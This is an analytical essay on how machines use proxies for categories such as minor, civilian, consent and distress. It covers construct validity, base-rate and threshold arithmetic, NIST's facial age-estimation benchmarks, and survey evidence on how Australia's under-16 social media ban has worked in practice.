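# Machine-detectable proxies for civilian, minor, consent and distress, and where they fail

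## What these categories are, and how a machine comes to detect them

Civilian, minor, consent and distress are categories that change how one person may treat another. Soldiers may not attack a civilian who takes no part in the fighting. A shop may not sell a minor everything it sells an adult, a patient's consent separates surgery from assault, and someone in distress has a claim on the help of others. No sensor registers any of the four. Cameras produce pixels, databases hold records and microphones capture sound, so engineers who want a system to respond to one of these categories must pick something detectable to stand in for it. That stand-in is a proxy: a feature, or a score built from several features, that a system uses in place of the category itself. (Discrimination lawyers use the word in a different sense, which Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, sets out for lending: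 a seemingly neutral feature, such as a ZIP code or a surname, that carries a protected trait.)

A journalist's request to a researcher at the University of Amsterdam shows how proxies come to replace these categories. The journalist wanted evidence for stricter rules on family vlogs, the monetised YouTube channels on which parents film their home life, and asked how often the children appeared in a year of one successful Dutch channel, which emotions they displayed, and how many scenes showed partial nudity. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the research team designed in response. One program finds people in a video frame, and an image model then classifies each person as "minor" or "adult" from the look of their face, not their date of birth. The project also offered proxies for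 distress and consent. An emotion classifier could turn a playful scream into a lasting record of high-intensity distress, and researchers could treat a video's public availability as a substitute for consent from the children in it, who cannot give it. The team halted the work before running the models, so the case shows the design choices but yields no error rates.

### Four kinds of category

A category is morally loaded when placing someone in it changes what others may do to that person or owe them. Mistakes about such a category therefore wrong somebody, and the direction of the mistake determines who. An adult whom a system takes for a minor loses access to something lawful, while a minor whom it takes for an adult loses protection.

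The four categories differ in what makes them true of a person. Whether someone is a minor depends on their date of birth and the legal age limit, and the obstacles to establishing it are practical, such as a missing or forged document. Civilian status depends on role and conduct. People who don't belong to a fighting force are civilians, but they lose the protection of that status while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether a person is protected can therefore change within an afternoon, even though they look the same.

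Consent is a communicative act in which one person permits another to do a particular thing. Whether someone consented depends on what passed between the two people and on whether the person who agreed was free, informed and competent to agree. A ticked box is only evidence of consent. Distress is an inner state. Whether a person is distressed does not depend on their facial expression, and other people can only infer it. Some philosophers hold that consent is also a state of mind, which words only report, and on their view it is closer to distress.

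*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes proxy outcomes that break down because nobody can observe the target from those that break down because practical barriers prevent people from measuring it. Age belongs to the second group. A researcher can collect birth dates for a few thousand volunteers, run the face model on their photographs and count the mistakes. Distress can be checked only against further proxies, either what people report about themselves or what annotators think they see. Civilian status and consent fall between the two groups, since an investigator can sometimes establish them afterwards from witnesses and documents, though hardly for every case that a system processes.

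### From concept to action

The steps from a word in a statute to the treatment of a person are concept, operational definition, observable feature, label, score, threshold and action. People make a choice at each step, and each can introduce its own kind of error.

The first step is to narrow a concept to a written rule about which observations count. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, takes from political science the term "background concept" for the loose family of meanings that a word carries. Someone must reduce these meanings to an explicit definition before anyone builds an instrument to measure the concept, and the paper argues for keeping the two stages separate. A definition can be wrong however good the instrument is, and people without technical training can argue about a definition far more easily than about a classifier. In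 the vlog project, the concern was child labour, and the team defined it operationally as the presence of a child in a frame. Frames of finished video leave out the hours of filming behind them. Because the team decided against keeping face files on individual children, its count also could not show whether one sibling works more than another.

The next stage is the feature, where the typical error is lost information. A face-based model has no usable input when a child looks away from the camera, even though a child seen from behind is just as relevant to a claim about labour.

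Labels, the answers attached to training examples, can bias a model in ways that more data won't fix. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of two co-workers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, adds photographs of women, and sees it improve. The other has a model that rates female job candidates as less suitable, adds more data on women, and sees no change. He had trained it on human assessors' ratings as a substitute for actual ability, and the added ratings had the same bias. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias. Enough data will average out random noise in a proxy label, but not noise that differs between groups. For instance, doctors more often miss conditions in women when self-reported pain is a symptom, so "diagnosed with the condition" is a biased label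 for "has the condition".

The model then turns features into a score, and errors at this step come from the training sample. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues raise the same worry about emotion models trained on adult actors and then used on children at home. A test set with the same gaps will hide the problem. In two common face benchmarks, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so a system could do badly on them and still get a good overall result.

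A threshold converts the score into a decision. The vlog team required a score of 0.9 before the software would treat an object as a person. The team set no explicit threshold for "minor" or "adult" and planned to take whichever class was more probable, which with two classes means a threshold of 0.5. Using that threshold implies that classifying a child as an adult is exactly as bad as the reverse.

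The last step is action, and people may act on a score in ways its builders never tested. Suresh and Guttag call this "deployment bias" and give the example of a risk tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which courts then use to help set sentence lengths. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues similarly fear that a family could face undeserved state intervention if their own counts present its child as exploited.

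### Construct validity, and why accuracy is no substitute

The issue along this chain is what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea into computer science. The concept, or construct, is something like risk of reoffending or teacher effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly. Analysts infer it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms others had blamed on biased data come from a mismatch between the construct and the way it was measured.

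Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability, which is only whether a measure gives the same answer twice. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness and 96 the next year, which is reason enough to distrust the measure. But a consistent measure can still be wrong, and Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity to examine. If a program scores distress from recorded voices, its scores should look plausible (face validity) and cover quiet distress as well as loud (content validity). They should agree with an established measure, such as a tested questionnaire (convergent validity), and not rise merely because a speaker is loud or has an unfamiliar accent (discriminant validity). They should also relate to things outside the program that distress relates to, such as seeking help later (predictive validity), and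 support what researchers already believe about distress (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens to callers once an emergency line starts to rely on the scores. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it.

Machine learning engineers usually check something much narrower: how often the model reproduces the labels on examples held back from training. COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Even a version that predicted every such arrest perfectly would count false arrests as crimes and miss every crime that led to no arrest. Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, its predictions would also reflect that difference. Jacobs and Wallach point out that comparing it with another tool would not help much if that tool also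 learned from arrests.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which a claim form does not show, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy, including honest errors. A model that predicted those labels with perfect accuracy would still flag people who had misread a question.

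Coston proposes comparing how well a model predicts acceptable proxies with how well it predicts a quantity it should not be predicting, such as race. The evaluator chooses that quantity, and the model passes only if it predicts every acceptable proxy better. In Coston's test on admissions data, the model passed for gender but not for race. A model that does not pass may still be valid, and a pass covers only the quantity the evaluator chose.

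Although the distinction is well established, accuracy still takes priority, partly because it is a single number. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose what their models should predict. Several set firm cut-offs for predictive performance but were willing to compromise on validity. One, who was modelling the complications of diabetes, began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which tracked the blood markers already in the data. (The aim was to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter in a clinic.) Another dropped a model for coeliac disease that predicted well, after realising that the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor. Interviews with fifteen people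 from the researchers' own professional networks cannot show how common either practice is, but they do show that the label is often whatever the available data will support, and that the accuracy figure does not reveal this.

### Base rates

Now suppose the label is sound. A detector can still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag, if the category is rare among the people it screens. That share of people is the base rate. Sensitivity is the proportion of people in the category whom the detector flags, and specificity is the proportion of people outside it whom the detector leaves alone. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flags that are right, follows from these by Bayes' theorem, as *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* sets out:

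positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 1% of a group of 10,000 people are in distress, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will flag 90 of the 100 who are in distress. It will also flag 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people, so about 15% of its 585 flags will be right. For convenience, a developer might test the same detector on a set in which half the people are in distress, and about 95% of its flags would then be right.

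People easily forget that the share of cases a test detects is different from the share of its positive results that are right. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that comes back positive for about 86% of men who have the disease. This does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has it. The effect can be large in practice. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, found specificity between 91% and 95%, but only 6% to 17% of the flags were right. For populations in which such events are rare, the estimate fell to 0.1%.

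### Where to set the threshold

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to the people whom the system flags. Let p be the probability that the category applies to a given person, C1 the cost of acting when it does not, and C2 the cost of failing to act when it does. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is the cheaper course only when

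p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same rule for trials, where C1 is how bad it is to convict an innocent person and C2 is how bad it is to acquit a guilty one. If the two are equal, the threshold for conviction is a 0.5 probability of guilt. If C1 is ten times C2, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

To reach 0.91 at a base rate of 1%, with sensitivity still at 90%, the detector in the example could wrongly flag no more than one in 1,100 of the people outside the category. It now flags one in twenty. If wrongly failing to act is instead ten times worse than wrongly acting, the threshold drops to about 0.09, and the detector's flag, which is right 15% of the time, is enough. The same flag that could never justify detaining someone may be a good reason to walk over and ask whether they are all right. Some rules treat one error as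 worse from the start. Age checks set a challenge age above the legal limit, and anyone whose estimated age falls below it goes on to a stronger check. Under the law of war, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

The formula's numbers for the harm of each kind of error are moral judgements, and the simple version leaves out the benefits of deciding correctly. A threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee nine mistaken acquittals for each mistaken conviction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the actual ratio depends on how the probabilities are spread across defendants. The probability, p, is a bigger problem. A classifier's output of 0.9 is a probability only if about nine in ten cases with that score turn out to be right in the population the system screens. Even then, it is the probability of the label, so a 95% chance that a benefit claim contains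 an inaccuracy is not a 95% chance of fraud. Scores can also drift, because a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law).

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that a high p is ever enough by itself. In a much-discussed hypothetical, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and no evidence shows which prisoner stood aside. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 0.99, well above the threshold, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that basis, because the figure describes the group and would be the same whatever the individual did. Defenders of the probabilistic view reply that it is a prejudice to prefer witnesses to statistics when witnesses are so often mistaken, and that all evidence works by placing a person in some class. They have a point about witnesses, but an automated score is much closer to the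 prison yard case than to testimony when it relies on the age, neighbourhood or contacts that a person shares with many others. Anyone who shares the intuition about the prisoner will want some evidence about the individual before acting on such a score.

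## Minor: estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software learns how faces look at each age from photographs of other people, and uses this to estimate a new person's age. It is not meant to identify the person, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining facial age estimation*. Shops and websites use it to keep minors away from alcohol or adult content. It could also be used to keep adults out of teenagers' chat rooms and to assess asylum seekers who have no papers.

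### From a photograph to a decision

A typical check has four steps. In the first, a detector finds the face. In the second, a liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a presentation on the age tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that systems in real use generally need a liveness check. NIST's tests leave it out, so their error rates apply only when nobody is trying to fool the camera.

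The third step is the estimator, a neural network trained on photographs of people of known age. It estimates the age of the person in a new photograph as a number, such as 36.4 years, after which the operator can delete the photograph. Age estimation is in one respect harder than face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. Recognition software relies on what stays constant in a face, and developers have gradually made it largely insensitive to lighting, pose and expression. An age estimator has to respond to creases and sun damage but ignore make-up, dry skin and a frown, and NIST's researchers say it is unclear whether developers can achieve this.

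Finally, a rule turns the estimate into a decision. A "Challenge-25" policy sets the challenge age at 25, usually for a legal limit of 18, which leaves a seven-year buffer against error. Someone who fails was estimated to be too young to be let in without further evidence, which doesn't establish that they are a minor.

Small details of this rule can change how many minors pass. NIST let developers submit a separate yes-or-no classifier for a given age, but five of the six in its first round compared their ordinary estimate with the threshold. The sixth, Unissey, accepted people estimated above 25 rather than at 25 or above. Its software gave ages in whole years, so this amounted to Challenge-26. The change lowered the share of girls aged 14 to 17 who passed as 25 from 12.7% to 7.4% without improving the estimates.

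### What the average error leaves out

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and actual age, whichever way the estimate is wrong:

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − actual age|

where N is the number of photographs. NIST uses it as the main measure of how well software estimates age, but considers it unsuitable for judging age checks. It treats overestimates and underestimates alike, whereas only a large overestimate lets a minor through. It can also hide differences between groups of people.

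Average error and the share of minors passed as adults can rank algorithms in opposite orders. On good-quality photographs of boys aged 14 to 17, an algorithm called roc-000 was wrong by 4.2 years on average and unissey-001 by 3.4, yet roc-000 passed 4.1% of the boys as 25 or older and unissey-001 passed 10.7%. For an age check, NIST therefore counts minors passed as adults (people under the legal limit whose estimate reaches the challenge age) separately from adults sent to another check (people over the limit whose estimate falls short of the challenge age).

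### The 2024 baseline

These figures come from *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's first test of age estimation in a decade. NIST ran six commercial prototypes on about eleven million photographs from four government collections: visa applications in Mexico, American arrest photographs, portraits taken in US immigration offices, and webcam pictures from border crossings. On the visa photographs, which NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years, but even the best new algorithm was more accurate than the 2014 leader on only 61% of the images.

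Errors rise steeply as people approach the age limit. On the immigration office portraits, roc-000 estimated 2% of 14-year-olds to be 25 or older, but 10% of 17-year-olds and 30% of 20-year-olds. The 20-year-olds matter where the limit is 21, as it is for alcohol in most of the United States. A test sample full of 14-year-olds will make a system look better than it is, since 17-year-olds are presumably much more likely to try to buy alcohol.

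The differences by region of birth were larger still for some algorithms. Neurotechnology-000 passed 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe as 25 or older, 36% of those born in East Asia, 76% of those born in East Africa and 84% of those born in West Africa. The West African sample was the smallest, at 316 men, but its margin of error was only about four percentage points. Dermalog-001 did worst with East European women, passing 31% of the 17-year-olds, compared with 4% of East European men of the same age. Hanaoka and colleagues expected such patterns to vary by developer, since each trains on its own photographs and software tends to do worse on groups that are scarce in them. NIST could not check this explanation because it tests algorithms without access to their training data.

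Four of the six algorithms passed markedly more girls than boys. At ages 14 to 17, yoti-001 passed 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys. Neurotechnology-000 passed more boys (24.8%) than girls (17.8%), and unissey-001's rates for the two were nearly equal.

Picture quality also matters. The algorithm that passed the fewest minors on office portraits, incode-000, passed 0.6% of boys and 3.3% of girls aged 14 to 17. On the border webcam pictures, which had worse lighting and odd head angles, it passed 6.5% of boys and 17.7% of girls. It is debatable which collection best represents someone at home with a phone. Robin Tombs, the chief executive of the age-check company Yoti, argues for the arrest photographs in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. He has an interest in the answer, but the border pictures, at 240 by 300 pixels, are poorer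 than a modern phone can produce.

In one test, NIST ran six algorithms on photographs of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. It used 1,991 of the pictures, taken between the ages of 20 and 43. A perfect estimate would rise by 1/365 of a year each day, but the algorithms' estimates changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one day to the next. All six also overestimated his age in nearly every picture. For much of the series he used the same camera and pose, so the daily changes must come from factors unrelated to age, such as his hair, his clothes, the lighting and noise in the camera sensor. In a separate one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates shifted even while he sat still, and shifted more when he talked, smiled or frowned. NIST did not test letting people try again, but variation on this scale would help a teenager who is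 allowed several attempts.

### The proxy inside the audit

NIST had no reliable record of ethnicity, so the researchers used country of birth as a proxy and grouped 34 countries into six regions. The arrest photographs had race labels, but the researchers judged them untrustworthy. A "West African" result therefore covers people born in Nigeria, Ghana or one of six other countries. This grouping merges many ethnic groups, including the Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo of Nigeria, and could hide differences between them.

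The researchers also left out countries with a long history of immigration from other continents, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, because birthplace there is a poor guide to ancestry. This was sensible, but the regional figures therefore include nobody born in London to Nigerian parents, although such people will face age checks under British law. Whether the error rates apply to them is a question of construct validity that cannot be determined from NIST's data. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card on one algorithm, still calls region of birth "often a strong indicator of a person's ethnicity".

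Skin tone was the obvious alternative. NIST rejected the Fitzpatrick scale, which AI researchers often use, because dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and because a photograph's colours depend on the lighting and the camera. Cheekbones, brows and jaws may also affect an estimate, as well as skin tone. The ages used in the test also come from records, so if an immigrant's file held the wrong birth date, the test would count a correct estimate as an error.

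### Raising the challenge age

An operator who wants to pass fewer minors can raise the challenge age, at the price of challenging more adults. Hanaoka and colleagues summarise the first side of this trade-off in a figure they call ineffectiveness:

ineffectiveness = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ × FPRᵢ) / Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

For each age i below the limit, wᵢ is the share of the population who are that age, pᵢ is the likelihood that such a person would try to get past the check, and FPRᵢ is the proportion of them whom the software passes. The researchers assumed that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, and admit that the assumption is ad hoc. A matching figure, inconvenience, averages the share of adults challenged, with every age from 18 to 71 counting equally. For yoti-001 and a legal limit of 18, the results were:

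| Challenge age | Minors passed | Adults challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 28 | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| 31 | 0.3% | 19.9% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 31 stops 26 more of every 1,000 minors who try to use the service and challenges 117 more of every 1,000 adults. If nine adults use the service for every minor who tries, that is about 40 extra adults challenged for each extra minor stopped. Whether to raise it depends on how much worse it is to admit a minor than to challenge an adult.

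Averaging over ages 18 to 71 makes the burden of being challenged look light, but it falls almost entirely on people in their late teens and twenties. A perfect estimator would challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, who make up 13% of the adults in this calculation. Yoti-001 challenged only 8.2% because it overestimated many young adults' ages, so part of its convenience comes from the same error that lets minors in.

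The table's figures for minors look too low. At a challenge age of 25, Yoti-001 passed 11.0% of 17-year-olds and 6.8% of 16-year-olds. Applying the stated weights to NIST's rates for each age gives an average of about 9%, rather than the table's 2.9%. At a challenge age of 28, the average is about 3% rather than 1.1%. Raising the challenge age reduces the rate by a similar proportion in both sets of figures, so the table is a better guide to that effect than to how many minors pass.

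Supporters of the technology can reasonably reply that operators can choose a safe buffer. Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon*, which covered a preview of the evaluation, suggested that with effective thresholds an estimate might work as well as checking the birth date on an identity document. But in 2024 the six algorithms needed challenge ages between 29 and 33 to pass no more than 1% of 17-year-olds on good photographs.

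### How far the gaps have closed

Developers can submit new algorithms to NIST at any time, and by August 2025 the updated edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* covered 33. The best, idemia-002, classified 1.9% of 17-year-olds in the office portraits as 25 or older, averaged over both sexes and the six regions, compared with 4.7% for the best algorithm in 2024. The worst classified 52% as 25 or older, so the choice of supplier matters more than the general state of the technology.

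Neurotechnology's second algorithm shows that a developer can greatly reduce errors for some groups without reducing them for others. Among 17-year-old men, it passed 10% of West Africans, down from 84% with the first algorithm, and 12% of East Africans, down from 76%. It passed 37% of East Asians, compared with 36% before.

Algorithms still often did poorly on East African women. Hanaoka reported in April 2025 that an Innovatrics algorithm had the lowest mean absolute error overall. At a challenge age of 25, it passed 20% of the 17-year-old East African women in NIST's sample but no East European men of the same age. The company's next version still passed 17% of these women, but idemia-002 passed only 3%, so the gap is not inherent in the method.

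The newest results suggest further progress, mostly among developers who had been behind. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, Dermalog had the lowest Challenge-25 rate of minors passed, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. Its two earlier entries had passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds. The new figure is within the margin of error of Idemia's from the year before, so the best performance has barely changed. Innovatrics and Cognitec both reduced their mean absolute error for East African women, but as the earlier Innovatrics result shows, an algorithm can have a low average error and still pass many girls as adults.

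No algorithm is best for every purpose. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings change with the ages tested, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold. A vendor can therefore usually find a favourable result to cite. Tombs, for instance, has publicised a mean absolute error of 1.71 years for Yoti's software. Biometric Update reports that this figure covers only white men aged 18 to 30 in sharp arrest photographs.

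Giving the software an earlier photograph of the same person, along with their age at the time, can improve its estimate. In Hanaoka's comparison, this cut Idemia's mean absolute error from 3.0 to 2.0 years and Neurotechnology's from 5.5 to 3.6. But somebody must first have established the person's age when the earlier photograph was taken, so the estimate no longer relies on the face alone.

NIST also runs a test for services meant only for teenagers aged 13 to 16. A younger child or an adult gets in wrongly if the software estimates their age within that band. ROC (2024), an American developer, describes the error for older users as the share of people aged 17 to 22 whom the software places between 13 and 16. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported mean absolute errors of 2.5 to 5.2 years for 13- to 16-year-olds in the first round.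 By October 2024 Yoti had cut its error to 1.88 years, the lowest at the time. But according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, its software would have correctly accepted only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds and wrongly accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12. ROC (2026) has since cited NIST's figures to claim the lowest error for this age group with an algorithm submitted that February, and Cognitec entered the top five in May.

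### Why 16 is harder than 18

Governments have begun to set a limit of 16 for social media. NIST's data do not show that age-estimation software is worse at judging younger faces. In the Mexican visa photographs, estimates were more accurate for children than for adults. The limit of 16 also did not require a wider buffer than a limit of 18. To pass no more than 5% of 15-year-olds, the six algorithms of 2024 needed challenge ages from 21 to 28, which is 5 to 12 years above the limit of 16. To pass no more than 5% of 17-year-olds, they needed challenge ages from 25 to 30, which is 7 to 12 years above the limit of 18.

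With a limit of 16 and a challenge age of 23, almost every 16- and 17-year-old entitled to use the service must prove their age some other way. The alternatives NIST lists include identity documents and payment cards issued only to people of the required age. But 16-year-olds can't get a credit card restricted to adults, and they are less likely than adults to have a driving licence. A social media service also has a younger audience than NIST's spread of ages from 18 to 71, so a larger share of its legitimate users would face the second check.

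If an operator drops the buffer and sets the threshold at 16 itself, the software has to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, when even a leading algorithm's average error for teenagers is close to two years. If its errors were evenly balanced between too high and too low, it would pass about half of those just under 16 and stop about half of those just over.

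## Minor: other evidence of age, and what age laws have produced

People whose age a face check can't settle have to show it some other way. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the field's first international standard sorts the methods. Verification compares a claim with an authoritative record, such as a passport. Estimation uses the body or behaviour, and inference uses information a company already holds, such as a purchase history. The oldest method is self-declaration, in which the user types in a birth date and the service accepts it without checking. Each method establishes a slightly different fact, and none quite establishes the age of the person using the service.

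### What each kind of evidence establishes

A passport comes closest to proving a user's age. It gives the birth date of the person it names, but it cannot show that this person is holding the phone. Services therefore match its photograph to a live image, so the check also depends on face recognition. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, expects a liveness check here too.

A credit card shows that a bank accepted the account holder as an adult, and a phone contract shows that an adult signed it. Using either as proof of a user's age assumes that the user is the account holder, but many teenagers have a phone on a parent's contract. Debit cards are even weaker evidence, because under-18s can have them.

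Device settings supply age information that someone entered earlier. An app can request a user's age band (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) from an Apple device without learning the birth date. This is better evidence than any camera could supply if a parent set up the child's account truthfully, but if the child has borrowed an older sister's tablet, the app receives the sister's age band.

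Behavioural systems establish only that someone uses a service, or writes, much as young people do. OpenAI began introducing one in its chatbot ChatGPT in January 2026. The system predicts whether a user is under 18 from the account's age, the times of day they are active, their usage patterns and their stated age. If there is too little information or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its under-18 settings, which restrict sexual role play and graphic violence, among other things. An adult wrongly given these settings can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity-checking company.

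This default means that some adults are treated as minors, which is reasonable when they only get a tamer chatbot and can correct the error with a selfie. But estimating age from a face is also error-prone, so a 17-year-old whom the model judged correctly might still appeal successfully. Appeals also give the company a biased sample of its mistakes, because adults treated as minors complain, while minors treated as adults have every reason to keep quiet. A developer who adjusted a model in response to complaints would gradually let more minors through. Labels are another difficulty for any behavioural model, since the easiest to obtain are users' declared ages, which the model is supposed to check.

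Before its under-16 law took effect, Australia's government tested more than 60 products from 48 providers and concluded that no single technology suited every use. Layered designs that started with inference and fell back on face estimates and then documents did better. But the later layers only check people the first one sends on, so they can't correct its mistakes about anyone else.

### Australia's under-16 rule

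Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The national regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties.

Platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 after that, according to eSafety's March compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Meta reported a first-year total of 1,536,000 on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). It had reported 756,000 by the end of June, so it removed about as many in the next five months as in the first seven. But one child may have had several accounts, some of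 them dormant, so we can't tell from these totals how many children lost access.

Surveys come closer to that. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the ban and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. About 37% of the children had an account both times, 13% had lost theirs, and 5% had gained one. The survey had no comparison group outside the ban. The children were also a few months older the second time, and more of them would normally have opened accounts by then, so the ban's effect may have been somewhat larger than the fall suggests.

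Use of the platforms fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 81.5%. The law restricts accounts, and children can still watch YouTube logged out or on a parent's profile, so the second figure is not the ban's failure rate. At the follow-up, 73.6% had used YouTube in the previous four weeks, but only 23.3% had their own account there. Having an account is itself a proxy for exposure to whatever legislators think is harmful about social media, and the survey suggests that children can easily be exposed without one.

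The same caution applies to a study in the *British Medical Journal*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, the study found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media three months into the ban. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) gives the age range as 12 to 17, which would include people the law does not cover.

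ABC News also states that 7 in 10 underage children still held accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. That figure comes from eSafety's survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds and covers only children who had an account on the given platform before the ban. Among all children in the survey, the share with any account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. Children themselves reported a smaller drop, perhaps partly because parents overestimate how much they know. In the children's survey, a third of the parents whose child had recently used social media were unaware of it, up from 23.3% before the ban.

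### Checks that failed and checks that never happened

An age law can fail because the detector gives wrong answers or because nobody runs it. eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and they could choose more than one reason:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of account holders |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
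| The platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child got round the check another way, such as with someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped the child get round it | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account, but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| The child appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

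Missing checks were far more common than mistaken ones. Apart from false birth dates, deliberate evasion was also less common than missing checks, probably because children seldom needed anything more elaborate. StratNews Global's *Australia threatens court action against social media giants* reports Meta's point that the government's own trial found "natural error margins" around the age of 16. Face estimates do have such margins, which may account for much of the 18.2%, but they cannot explain why half of the children had never faced a check.

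*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a July 2026 test that supports the same conclusion. The testers, who had run the government's trial, opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16 on nine of the ten platforms, and none of the nine asked for proof. The article's headline summary, that nine of ten platforms never asked, could wrongly suggest that the tenth did. Sixteen is a lawful age, so accepting these accounts was not in itself a mistake, but the test shows that a typed birth date was enough to open one. The testers concluded that the vetting stage meant to pick out likely minors for closer checks was not doing so.

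But a child who reports no age check may still have been checked. Some platforms run an inference model in the background to look for minors, and a child whom it wrongly passes as 16 will truthfully say that nobody asked. A survey therefore can't distinguish a detector that failed from one that was never run. eSafety's compliance report found both problems. Some platforms used no inference model for the ban at all, while others had models that seemed to need months to flag an account with confidence.

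Platforms also misused detectors that may have worked as designed. At least one platform invited users who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered their age wrongly. Someone who declares an age that will lose them their account is probably telling the truth, so the platform was replacing good evidence with worse. The invited users included 14- and 15-year-olds, the children whom a face estimate is most likely to mistake for 16 or older.

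Some platforms let users attempt an age check ten or more times, although good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. Attempts with the same face are not independent, so the real increase will be smaller, but a laboratory error rate based on single photographs will still underestimate how often minors pass when a service allows ten attempts.

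Some platforms required parents who reported their own child's account to prove they were the parent, with evidence such as a lawyer's letter, but asked for less from someone who claimed to be a parent and vouched that a child was 16. Others had moderators look through the account for signs of youth and left it open if they found none. Some platforms followed a better practice and treated a report as a reason for an age check, not as proof either way.

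eSafety saw no sign that platforms were widely shutting out people aged 16 or over. That is good news for older teenagers, but it is also what one would expect where few people face a check.

### Enforcement and the courts

To win a case, the regulator must prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps. Finding children on the platform is not enough, so the regulator has to examine the company's systems as a whole. A court will decide what was reasonable given the technology available. The law therefore sets no maximum share of minors a platform may miss. This standard protects companies from liability for unavoidable errors but makes enforcement slow.

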